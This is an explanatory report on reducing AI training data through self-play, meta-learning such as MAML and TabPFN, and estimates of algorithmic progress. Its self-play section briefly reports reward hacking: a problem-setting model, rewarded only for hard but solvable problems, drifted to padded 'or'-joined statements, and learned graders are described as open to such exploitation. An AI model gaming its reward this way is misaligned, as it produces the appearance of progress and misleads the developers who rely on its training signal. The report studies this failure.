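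The comparison is less favourable to Zhao and colleagues' method when both methods start from the same model. Starting from the general version of Qwen2.5, that rival reached 48.6 after training on 57,000 human-made questions, while theirs reached about 46.8. Starting from the coding version, their method beat all the rivals they tested. In these experiments, self-set tasks did about as well as human-made ones.

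Practising on problems it writes itself can also help a model solve problems that were at first too hard for it. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a mathematical argument. They gave it 3,323 problems. For each unsolved problem, one copy of the model wrote an easier, related one. A second copy tried to solve both. A third, the guide, scored how relevant and clearly stated the new problem was.

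The 7-billion-parameter model generated over 6 billion tokens during the run, which takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, not counting the training updates. According to a fitted curve, the method would eventually solve 7% more problems than ordinary reinforcement learning. After about 200 rounds, the model had solved more of the problems than a version with 671 billion parameters.

That last comparison favours the small model. It had eight attempts at each problem in every round, and a proof in any round counted, while the large model had four attempts in all. The results on the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved are better evidence. The new method solved almost 10% of them, though it had made about twice as many attempts as ordinary reinforcement learning.

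### How self-set problems go wrong

In Go, the opponent adjusts the difficulty automatically, but a model that sets its own problems has to learn which problems are useful, and its reward may not measure usefulness. Bailey and colleagues removed the guide's score and rewarded new problems only for being hard but solvable. Late in the run, the model mostly wrote statements that joined many alternatives with "or", and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. It produced more solvable problems than before but solved fewer of the original ones. The predicted final solve rate fell from 67.1% to 65.5%, a small drop, but larger than the 1.1% uncertainty in the fit.

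Keeping the problem-setter fixed avoided this decline, but the solver soon mastered the problems the fixed copy tended to write, and few useful ones were left. This version did worse than the other two, though still better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

Training the solver can also go wrong. With one common training method, the solver's answers to a given problem became almost identical, so it solved each problem either every time or never. The problem-setter then earned no reward and stopped learning, and self-play added nothing to the final result. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training only on correct answers to problems that the solver failed at least half the time.

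Other systems have similar weaknesses. In *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) found that the problem-setter collapsed without stabilising measures, because too few of its attempts passed the checker. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, reports that small models often stop improving within a few rounds, while larger ones improve more slowly but for longer. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), cites research that treats collapse as the normal outcome unless developers control which examples enter training and tie the reward to something outside the model.

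A reliable checker provides that tie. In mathematics and code, the checker can be exact, like the rules of Go. Learned graders are more vulnerable to reward hacking, so DeepSeek's team avoided them for R1-Zero. The team later used one to train the final model, DeepSeek-R1, for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates, for the same reason.

A model that grades its own answers may miss its mistakes. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained on their own judgements settled on confident wrong answers. It proposes rewarding questions on which several models disagree. Disagreement can expose an error that only one model makes, but not one that they all share.

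Writing and other open-ended tasks also lack a measure of difficulty. In mathematics, a success rate of 30% shows that a problem is hard but possible. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that without a way to tell success from failure, a model may alternate between trivial and impossible tasks. The model also tends to propose familiar, tidy tasks and neglect rarer ones, such as those involving subtle metaphor. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) attempts self-play without a verifier, but still has to filter out invalid problems and watch for a solver that specialises too narrowly.

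### The human contribution that remains

In Go, self-play removes nearly all need for human data. The program trained without any human games, though people designed the learning method and supplied the rules, the scoring system and a few facts about the board, such as its symmetry.

For language models, "zero data" means that developers add no human examples after pretraining. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that much depends on the starting model. The table gives the average of coding and mathematics scores before and after the same kind of training.

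| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

Llama started with the lowest score and gained the least, although it had more parameters than two of the Qwen models. Human-made questions helped it slightly more, raising its score by 4.5 points. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started with the same score, but the larger one gained more, so the initial score alone doesn't predict how much a model will gain.

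Human-written problems can also give self-play a direction. When Bailey and colleagues had their model invent problems without seeing the unsolved ones and without the guide, it wrote many difficult problems but did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original set. Most of that set came from mathematics problems written by people. The researchers had also read samples of the model's problems and revised the guide's instructions until it gave lower scores to problems with the flaws they had seen.

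The peer-reviewed account of DeepSeek's work finds a similar limit. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude that the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute, not large-scale human annotation. But R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so they added conversational examples, some of which people had rewritten or checked, and rewards for helpful answers. The finished model scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, while its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, rose from 24.7 to 87.6.

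Self-play therefore shifts much of the need for human data to the checker and the starting model. This can still save a great deal of human work, because a person who writes a solution provides one example, whereas Python or Lean can check as many answers as the available compute allows. In mathematics and programming, compute can replace human solutions on a large scale, but it replaces far fewer of them on tasks where no one can write a reliable checker.

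None of these language-model experiments shows how much pretraining text self-play could replace, because each began with a model already pretrained on a large amount of text. A direct test would pretrain several models of the same size on different amounts of text, give each the same self-play training and compare the results. If a model pretrained on a tenth of the text caught up, self-play would substitute for pretraining data. If the gap stayed the same or widened, self-play would mainly help a model get more out of the text it had already learned from.

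## Meta-learning: training on many tasks to need less data on the next

Whereas self-play gives a learner more practice on one kind of task, meta-learning spreads practice over many related tasks, so that the learner needs fewer examples of the next one. A student who knows Italian needs fewer lessons to learn Spanish, but had to learn Italian first. Meta-learning likewise moves much of the need for data and compute to the training on earlier tasks.

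### The outer loop and the inner loop

Ordinary training has one loop, which adjusts a model until it does a single task well. Meta-learning has an inner loop that learns one task from a few examples, and an outer loop that runs the inner loop on many tasks and adjusts how it learns.

Suppose each task is to tell two handwritten characters apart. For every pair of characters, the developer puts some images in a learning set S and others in a test set Q. The inner loop learns from S, and its mistakes on Q show how well it learned. The outer loop then adjusts θ, the numbers that control the inner loop, to reduce

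average over tasks of loss(learn(θ, S), Q)

Memorising S doesn't help because Q contains different images, so the outer loop has to find a θ that lets the inner loop learn from a few examples. Depending on the method, θ is a model's starting parameters, a whole network that does the learning, or the rule that updates a model's parameters.

### How the number of tasks reduces the examples per task

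Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, worked out how far experience of other tasks can reduce the examples needed for each one. He assumed that all the tasks can use the same features of the data, such as the strokes that make up any written character. A network with W parameters computes k features, and each task combines them in its own way. For a fixed accuracy, the number of examples needed per task is then at most proportional to k + W/n, where n is the number of tasks. The general form is

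m = a + b/n

Here m is the number of examples per task, a is the number a task would need if the features were already known, and b is the number needed to learn the features, which is split across the n tasks. For yes-or-no tasks, Baxter also proved a lower limit on m of the same form.

The table uses a = 20 and b = 10,000 as an illustration.

| Tasks | Examples per task | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
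| 1 | 10,020 | 10,020 |
| 10 | 1,020 | 10,200 |
| 100 | 120 | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 210,000 |

As tasks are added, the number of examples needed per task falls steeply at first and then levels off near 20. The total never falls, so a developer who cares about only one task saves no data. But once the features are known, a new task needs about 20 examples instead of 10,020.

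Tasks and examples per task are gross complements on this curve, meaning that their elasticity of substitution is below 1. The elasticity is σ = 1 − a/(2m), where m is the number of examples per task and a is the minimum m can reach, however many other tasks are added. It falls from 0.99 with ten tasks to 0.67 with a thousand, and approaches 0.5 as m approaches a.

The guarantee for new tasks also requires the outer loop to train on enough tasks. Baxter's upper bound on that number grows in proportion to W, which can be very large, but far fewer may be enough in practice. He describes an experiment in which features learned from 400 Japanese characters worked for about 2,600 others, although the network had several hundred thousand parameters. The guarantee covers only average performance on new tasks from the same source as the training tasks, so the learner can still do badly on some of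 them.

### A learned starting point

In model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, θ is the set of parameters from which a model starts each new task. The inner loop is ordinary training for one or a few steps:

φ = θ − η·∇L(θ, S)

The gradient ∇L shows how the loss on the learning set changes with each parameter, and η sets the step size. The outer loop measures the loss of the adjusted parameters φ on the test set and changes θ to reduce it. The resulting θ only has to be a starting point from which a short gradient step greatly improves performance on a task, even if it does no task well before that step.

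Finn and colleagues tested MAML on photographs from five classes absent from its training data. With one labelled photograph per class, it classified about 49% of new photographs correctly. A network trained conventionally on the same earlier classes reached 29% with one photograph per class and 50% with five. On this test, MAML therefore needed about a fifth as many new examples for similar accuracy. *Learning Reward Function with Matching Network for Mapless Navigation* mentions MAML's use in reinforcement learning, where a learned starting point lets a system quickly learn a good strategy for a new task.

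The method needs many labelled tasks, and each outer step takes more compute than an ordinary training step because the program has to calculate how a change in θ would alter φ. The memory and compute needed for this calculation grow with the number of inner steps.

### Learning in a network's activations

A network can also learn a new task while its parameters stay fixed, by storing what it has found out so far in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads a series of inputs. RL² (Duan et al., 2016) used this idea to train a network with a memory on a series of related reinforcement-learning tasks. The memory carried over from one attempt at a task to the next.

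For example, a machine might have two buttons, one that always pays out and one that never does, with the good button differing from machine to machine. A network that has practised on many such machines can learn to press either button once, stay if it pays and switch if it doesn't, so it needs only one trial on each new machine. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes this kind of training as giving the network a prior, a set of expectations about which tasks are likely, which new observations update. The memory of OpenAI's robot-hand policy worked similarly.

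Language models do something comparable, known as in-context learning. If a prompt contains three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a capable model will usually supply the French. The model learns to do this during ordinary pretraining, without an outer loop designed for the purpose, because web text contains lists, translations and worked examples in which the earlier part helps to predict the later part. The new task needs only three examples, but the model has already trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of text. It must also process the examples again for every prompt, unless the developer stores the intermediate results.

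DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) extended the RL² approach to a vast pool of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent had to discover the rules of unfamiliar tasks by trial and error, and it adapted about as quickly as human players. Networks adapted better when they were larger, had longer memories, or had trained on a wider variety of tasks. Training also depended on selecting tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, as it does for models that set their own problems.

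### TabPFN and its 130 million synthetic tables

The best-measured example of meta-learning is prediction from tables of data. A hospital might have a table with a row for each patient and want to predict one column, such as whether the patient returns within a month, from the others. Such tables are often small. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that 76% of the datasets on the sharing site OpenML have fewer than 10,000 rows. For two decades, the strongest methods combined many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Users train these models from scratch on each table.

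Hollmann and colleagues instead trained one network, TabPFN, to make predictions for any small table. TabPFN uses a form of in-context learning. It takes the labeled and unlabeled rows together as input and predicts the missing labels in one pass, without changing its parameters.

They trained it entirely on artificial tables, which a program made as follows:

1. It draws the size and difficulty of the table at random and builds a random network of causes and effects.
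2. It feeds random numbers into the causes and computes the effects, using small neural networks, decision trees and other functions, with noise added at each link.
3. It picks some points in the network as the columns of the table and one as the label.
4. It distorts some columns and deletes some values, because real tables are also skewed and incomplete.

For each table, the program hid some labels, and training adjusted the network to give the correct labels a higher probability. This makes its predictions approximate Bayesian predictions, with the table-making program as the prior. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the network's estimates of its own uncertainty therefore depend closely on how people designed that program.

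Training took about 2 million steps with 64 tables each, or about 130 million tables in total. Each table had up to 2,048 training rows and 160 columns, so the network processed on the order of 100 billion artificial rows. One training run took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

The tests used 29 real classification datasets, where the label is a category, and 28 regression datasets, where it is a number. All had at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. The table compares TabPFN with CatBoost, the strongest tree method at default settings. On each dataset, the best method scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Tuning could take up to four hours.

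| Method | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, default settings | 0.752 | 0.872 |
| CatBoost, tuned | 0.822 | 0.875 |
| TabPFN, default settings | 0.939 | 0.923 |
| TabPFN, tuned | 0.952 | 0.968 |

With default settings, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds to learn from a classification dataset and make predictions, and 4.8 seconds for a regression dataset. It still did better than every individual method that Hollmann and colleagues tuned for four hours. In classification, it also beat AutoGluon, a program that tunes and combines many models, by 0.939 to 0.914. TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the other methods on eight processor cores, but giving the others a graphics card did not improve their results.

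TabPFN reduced the data needed much less than the time needed. With half the training rows, it did about as well as CatBoost did with all of them at its default settings, a twofold reduction in data. The reduction in time was about 5,000-fold compared with four hours of tuning. The artificial tables mainly replace the work of finding a good method for each dataset, and to a lesser extent replace real training rows.

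The system's development also used real data. Hollmann and colleagues chose the settings of the table-making program partly by testing trained networks on a separate collection of real datasets. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), from Prior Labs, the company that now develops the system, reports that further training on real tables improved a later version.

### Where TabPFN's advantage ends

The 2025 network was meant for small tables. Hollmann and colleagues advised using tree methods for datasets above 10,000 rows and for regression problems in which the label jumps abruptly. The network compares every row with the others, so its compute grows with the square of the number of rows. Training on other tables also helps less when a table is large, because its own rows are enough to learn most of its patterns.

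Later versions raised the limits, as the sizes in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) show.

| Version | Maximum rows | Maximum columns | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 (Hollmann and colleagues) | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53–58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

A network can accept a million rows and still predict less well than a conventional model. In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) tested eleven methods on 142 datasets. The three pretrained networks, including TabPFN-2.6, matched or beat conventional methods on datasets of up to 100,000 rows but lost on larger ones. The result for larger datasets is partly an assumption, because two of the three networks did not run on them and received the score of an untuned tree method instead.

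The pretrained networks also lost on grouped data, where the new rows come from a source missing from the training rows, such as patients at a new hospital. Predicting well on such data requires identifying which patterns will hold elsewhere, and the artificial tables had provided little training in that.

Prior Labs responded by changing the artificial tables for TabPFN-3.5, released in September 2026, to include more realistic grouped data, more very wide tables and more columns with many categories. The company reports that the model ranks first on seven benchmarks. On TabArena, a standard collection of 51 datasets, the strongest version beat the best conventional method in 96% of comparisons and the best rival pretrained network in 57%.

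In these results, tuned conventional networks still did better on grouped data, large tables and predictions about later periods. When tables with more than 100,000 rows were excluded, TabPFN-3.5 matched them on grouped data and data that changes over time. The developer ran these tests itself, and it departed slightly from the benchmark's procedure by giving its models the group labels on some of the grouped datasets.

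The pattern is similar on medical data. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 on a diabetes dataset and XGBoost, a tree method, scored 0.828, a gap smaller than the reported spread of the scores. XGBoost scored higher on two intensive-care databases, by 0.819 to 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.792 to 0.759 on eICU, and these gaps were well outside the spread. Another comparison reached the conclusion stated in its title, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*.

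### Learned optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's parameters. People designed the standard optimizers by hand, and users have to choose settings such as the learning rate. A learned optimizer replaces the rule with a small neural network. In the inner loop, this network trains another model. The outer loop adjusts the network so that training is faster or ends at a lower loss.

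Google's VeLO (2022) is the largest well-known attempt to learn an optimizer. Its outer loop trained models on a wide variety of tasks and used about 4,000 TPU-months of compute, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for a month. VeLO's developers reported that it needed no tuning and often trained models faster than a tuned conventional optimizer. But Rezk and colleagues tested it independently in 2023 and found that one setting still needed adjusting for each problem, and that VeLO was not faster than its competitors at reducing the training loss.

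A better optimizer mainly saves compute and the user's time, if it saves anything. It reaches a given loss in fewer steps and may use fewer fresh examples. But it gives the model no knowledge of the new task, so it does little for someone with only a handful of examples.

### Learning rules discovered by search

The outer loop can also search for the learning rule. In reinforcement learning, this rule determines what an agent predicts about the future and how it changes its behaviour after each result. Researchers have designed these rules by hand for decades. Oh et al. (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used a program to find one by training agents in very simple artificial environments. The resulting rule also worked on Atari video games, though it did not match the best hand-designed rules.

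*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) did the same with complex environments. A separate network, the meta-network, computes the rule by which a population of agents learns. The program uses the agents' combined experience to work out which changes to the meta-network would make them learn better, applies those changes and repeats the process. The agents came to predict things nobody had specified, such as large rewards some way ahead and how varied their own future actions would be.

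According to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary, the rule discovered on 57 Atari games scored 13.86 on those games and outperformed rules designed by people. The score is an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. The rule also worked in ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack. These results are more informative than the Atari score because the search had not used those three sets of games. A rule discovered on a broader set of environments did better still, and Lehman (2025), in *AI that develops its own algorithms*, notes that performance rose with the number of distinct environments.

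Such a rule could reduce the experience an agent needs, but a high score alone doesn't measure the reduction. The search also automates work that researchers would otherwise do.

### Tasks that differ from the training tasks

Past experience misleads a learner when the new task is different. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* gives the example of a student who knows Italian and, when learning Spanish, says *cane* for "dog" instead of *perro*. The network that learned to try one button has the same weakness. On a new machine where the better button pays 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, it settles on the worse button in a fifth of cases.

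Earlier tasks help more when the new task is similar to them. Suppose each task is to estimate one number from measurements with a variance of 1, and the true number typically differs from the average across tasks by 0.1. By the same formula as for a biased simulator, knowing that average from earlier tasks is as informative as 1/0.1² = 100 measurements. With ten measurements of a new task, using the average as well cuts the expected squared error from 0.1 to about 0.009.

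If the new number instead differs from the average by 1, a learner that still gives the average the weight of 100 measurements has an expected squared error of 0.83, about eight times the error from using the ten measurements alone. The experience helps only if the difference is below about 0.35. A learner with more varied experience would give the average less weight, which reduces its error on unusual tasks but saves it fewer measurements on typical ones.

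Developers therefore want training tasks that cover the tasks a system may face later. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes that reinforcement-learning algorithms often transfer poorly to new environments, so the favourable results of Oh and colleagues are notable. But they tested only in games, so their results don't show whether a rule found on digital tasks would suit work in the physical world or an office.

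### Varied tasks as the scarce input

A program can generate as many artificial tables as the developer has compute for, and a simulator can likewise generate games or robot tasks. In Forethought's terms, this solves a shortage of quantity but not of coverage. Another 130 million tables from the original TabPFN program would have contained few realistic examples of hospitals that differ from one another. TabPFN-3.5 narrowed that gap after people found it with a new benchmark and rewrote the program.

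Compute can replace many examples of a new task, provided someone has supplied varied and relevant tasks to practise on. Baxter's bound on the number of tasks, the Adaptive Agent's gains from a richer pool of tasks and the gains Oh and colleagues got from more environments all reflect this need. Writing such tasks takes knowledge of what real problems look like, and for TabPFN that knowledge came partly from real datasets.

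### When the outer loop repays its cost

If the outer loop takes F hours and saves s hours each time someone uses the result, it breaks even after F/s uses. One TabPFN training run took 2,688 hours on a single graphics card, or two weeks on eight. A user who would otherwise tune a tree method for four hours saves almost all of that time. If an hour on the graphics card counts the same as an hour on the eight-core machine, the run breaks even after about 670 datasets. A method that thousands of people download will easily be used on more datasets than that, but a firm with ten tables could not justify the run on time saved alone.

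Training can pay for itself much sooner where data is expensive. If the card rented for $1 an hour, the run would cost about $2,700. In a medical study that costs $100 per patient, avoiding 27 patients would cover that, and halving a study of 1,000 patients would save $50,000. The $2,700 covers only the final run, not the research, the failed attempts or the design of the artificial tables.

TabPFN can take more time overall than CatBoost when it makes many predictions from one table. For a table with 10,000 rows and ten columns, the 2025 version of TabPFN took 0.2 seconds to predict a single new row, while CatBoost took 0.0002 seconds. After about 72,000 such predictions, made one at a time, the extra prediction time would cancel out the four hours saved on tuning. Prior Labs later offered a way to convert TabPFN's predictions for a given table into a small, fast model that keeps most of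 the accuracy.

VeLO's training took 4,000 TPU-months, which is much harder to recover. An optimizer that halves training compute would have to replace 8,000 TPU-months of ordinary training to make up for that, and one that saves 10% would have to replace 40,000. The largest developers train on that scale, but they would recover the compute only if the optimizer worked on models far bigger than those in its outer loop, and the independent tests gave no reason to expect any saving. There may also be little time to recover the compute before a better model is released. Prior Labs released TabPFN-2.5 in November 2025, TabPFN-3 in May 2026 and TabPFN-3.5 in September, so the first two were each replaced within months.

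## Algorithmic progress measured as compute and data saved

Network designs, optimizers and datasets improve AI in different ways, so researchers need a common unit to compare them with one another and with increases in compute. They usually measure how much less training compute is needed to reach the same capability. For example, if a 2023 method needs a tenth of the compute that a 2021 method needed, efficiency grew by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

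### Effective compute

Effective compute is the compute a developer uses multiplied by this efficiency gain. If a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²² operations and methods have become ten times more efficient since 2021, its effective compute is 5 × 10²³ operations. The model should be about as good as one trained with that many operations using 2021 methods.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so forecasts of it depend heavily on the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, effective compute grows 15-fold a year if methods improve threefold a year, and 50-fold if they improve tenfold. After three years, the second forecast is 37 times the first.

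The calculation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, such a method would shift the line left without changing its slope.

### Falling compute at a fixed score

The most direct way to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress is to choose a score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a line through their compute and release dates. Aaron Scher did this in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), using estimates of training compute and fitting a separate line for each score on a general index of model ability. In the weighted average of the slopes, the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of about 60 a year, but the median was a factor of 16.

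The two figures differ so much because each line rests on a handful of models. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's overview for Epoch AI, gives an example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that gain were repeated every month, the rate would be 5¹², or about 240 million times a year. One of Scher's lines implies 30,000 times a year. In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, Scher prefers the median because such outliers affect it less. He also accepts that the data omits proprietary models without good compute estimates, though he expects this to make the estimate too low.

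### A statistical model of score, compute and date

The other approach fits one formula to all the models at once. In its simplest form,

score = a·log₁₀(C) + b·t + constant

where C is training compute and t is the date in years. The coefficient a is the number of points gained from ten times the compute, and b is the number gained each year at fixed compute. A year of progress is then worth as much as multiplying compute by 10^(b/a).

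Suppose a model's score rises by 5 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and by 5 points with each year of algorithmic progress. A year of algorithmic progress is then equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. If each tenfold increase in compute instead raises the score by 10 points, the same yearly progress is equivalent to only 3.2 times the compute. An error in the estimated gain from compute therefore has a large effect on the estimated rate of algorithmic progress.

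Ho, Rahman, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a more detailed version, a scaling law with an added term for the date. They fitted it to over 200 language-model results from 2012 to 2023 on two text collections, and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8 times a year, usually rounded to 3. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* originally gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The published version gave a wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, equivalent to gains of between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

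The model assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any date, but a developer with more compute may also have better methods. The fit then counts gains from methods as gains from compute, so a is too high and the estimated rate too low. If developers with little compute have the better methods, a is too low and the estimated rate too high. As Ho acknowledges, Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than the estimate in one of Ho's papers.

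Both approaches depend on benchmarks, and developers can tune a model to do well on a benchmark without improving it as much at real work. Both also largely miss post-training, the reinforcement learning and other training that follows pretraining, because developers publish little about how much compute it takes.

### Published estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) places models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale of capability. Its main statistical estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year. A different fitting method gave a factor of 20, and direct comparisons of models gave about 10, with individual results from 2 to 400. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also published a statistical estimate in 2025.

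After reviewing the literature, Ho judged in 2026 that algorithmic progress was about tenfold a year, counting all training compute and including gains from better data.

| Source | Gain per year | Interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 1.5–64 (90%) | Statistical model, pretraining only |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2–50 (95%, across model families) | Statistical model |
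| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3 | 2–40 (95%) | Statistical model |
| Scher (2025) | 16 (median) | 2–200 (80%, around his overall guess of 20) | Falling compute at fixed scores |
| Ho (2026) | 10 | 2–50 (80%) | Judgement from the literature |

These studies use overlapping data and share some weaknesses, so their agreement on a rate of several times a year is weaker evidence than five independent measurements would be. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar figures: the 2024 estimate, a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 3 times a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The last figure measures something different, the fall in the price of running openly available models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. A model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train, as the small, over-trained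 models described earlier show.

A newer estimate from October 2026 is lower. Tadepalli combines the running-cost figure with three estimates based on training and puts progress at about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. He notes that existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

Progress in post-training is harder to express as a yearly rate. Ho cites an estimate he made with Arden Berg that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved on science and mathematics tests by about as much as if pretraining compute had increased tenfold. But these models also use much more compute to answer each question, which the estimate doesn't include.

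### Gains that grow with scale

A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year seems high. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should be about a million times as efficient. Ho points out that the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a gain.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains to specific changes. They began with a small, 3.6-million-parameter version of the modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They replaced its components with older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

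Most changes mattered little. A better way of representing the order of words made training 1.44 times as efficient, a newer activation function 1.17 times, and a newer learning-rate schedule less than 1.05 times. The gains also didn't multiply. If they had, four of the changes together would have made training 3.43 times as efficient. The team measured only 1.33 times when it reversed all four at once, or 2.7 times when it compared individual training curves. An old component may work worse in a new design than in the one it was made for, so testing components separately can exaggerate their value.

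The team then compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that dominated language modelling before the transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier ones, whereas a transformer can compare all the tokens in a passage directly. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶.

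The fitted curves show why the advantage grows. With C for training compute, they are

transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

To match a transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The transformer's compute advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, increasing by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in C.

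Switching from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's also improves compute efficiency more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues calculate an almost tenfold gain at 2 × 10²³ operations, their estimate of the 2025 frontier. They used Hoffmann's published constants, but the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues reduce the gain to about 4.7-fold.

The extrapolated total gain over an LSTM at that frontier is 21,400-fold. Switching to transformers trained by Kaplan's rule accounts for a factor of 846, and the Chinchilla correction for a factor of almost 10. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.7, including a factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Because the factors multiply, the team compares their logarithms and attributes 91% of the gain to the first two changes, which depend on scale.

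For 2012 to 2023, the same method gives a total gain of 6,930-fold, or a factor of 2.23 a year, compared with about 22,000-fold in the 2024 study. A revised calculation in the paper lowers the total to 3,360-fold, or a factor of about 2.1 a year.

The measured rate also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts design every year with a growing budget. The design's efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, even though the developer has invented nothing. The design is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so that comparison gives a rate of zero. A steady rate in the historical record may therefore reflect growing budgets more than a steady supply of new ideas.

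The main weakness is that the experiments were small. The largest runs used about 10¹⁸ operations, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷, so the result at 10²³ extends the curves by at least five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues held the loss measured at 10¹⁶ operations fixed and changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, the 2023 total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. These totals correspond to 1.8 to 2.6 times a year, so the yearly rate is less sensitive to this change than the total is.

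The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Better settings could narrow the gap or change the slope. A larger experiment would help settle this. If the curves hold, an LSTM would need over 200 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁹ operations. That is about 2 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1% of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

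### Better data counted as better algorithms

Beren Millidge argues instead in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Early developers trained models on barely filtered web pages, while later ones use carefully processed and often machine-written text aimed at the skills they want models to learn. Developers also pay heavily for data. Ho notes that Surge AI, one of their suppliers, had revenue of over $1 billion.

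In September 2026, Patel and Han tested this experimentally in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one open training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the different combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, made up of pages that a trained classifier picked as useful from a much larger collection.

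They compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because the models were trained on different text and their losses weren't comparable. Newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Here too, the gains didn't fully multiply. Their product is 44, but moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 raised efficiency 1.57 times a year, or only about 15-fold in total.

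That yearly rate is about half the usual estimate of 3. Patel and Han give several reasons why the rate may be too low. Some changes to model design mainly prevent failures in large training runs, so they let developers use more compute without making small runs more efficient. The experiment also tuned few settings and left out post-training, synthetic data and improvements that make models cheaper to run.

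Data quality may matter less for large models. A small model can't store much, so poor text wastes its capacity, while a large one can take in a wider mix. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same text many times. The 12-fold gain from data may therefore be smaller for frontier models, but the experiment can't show by how much.

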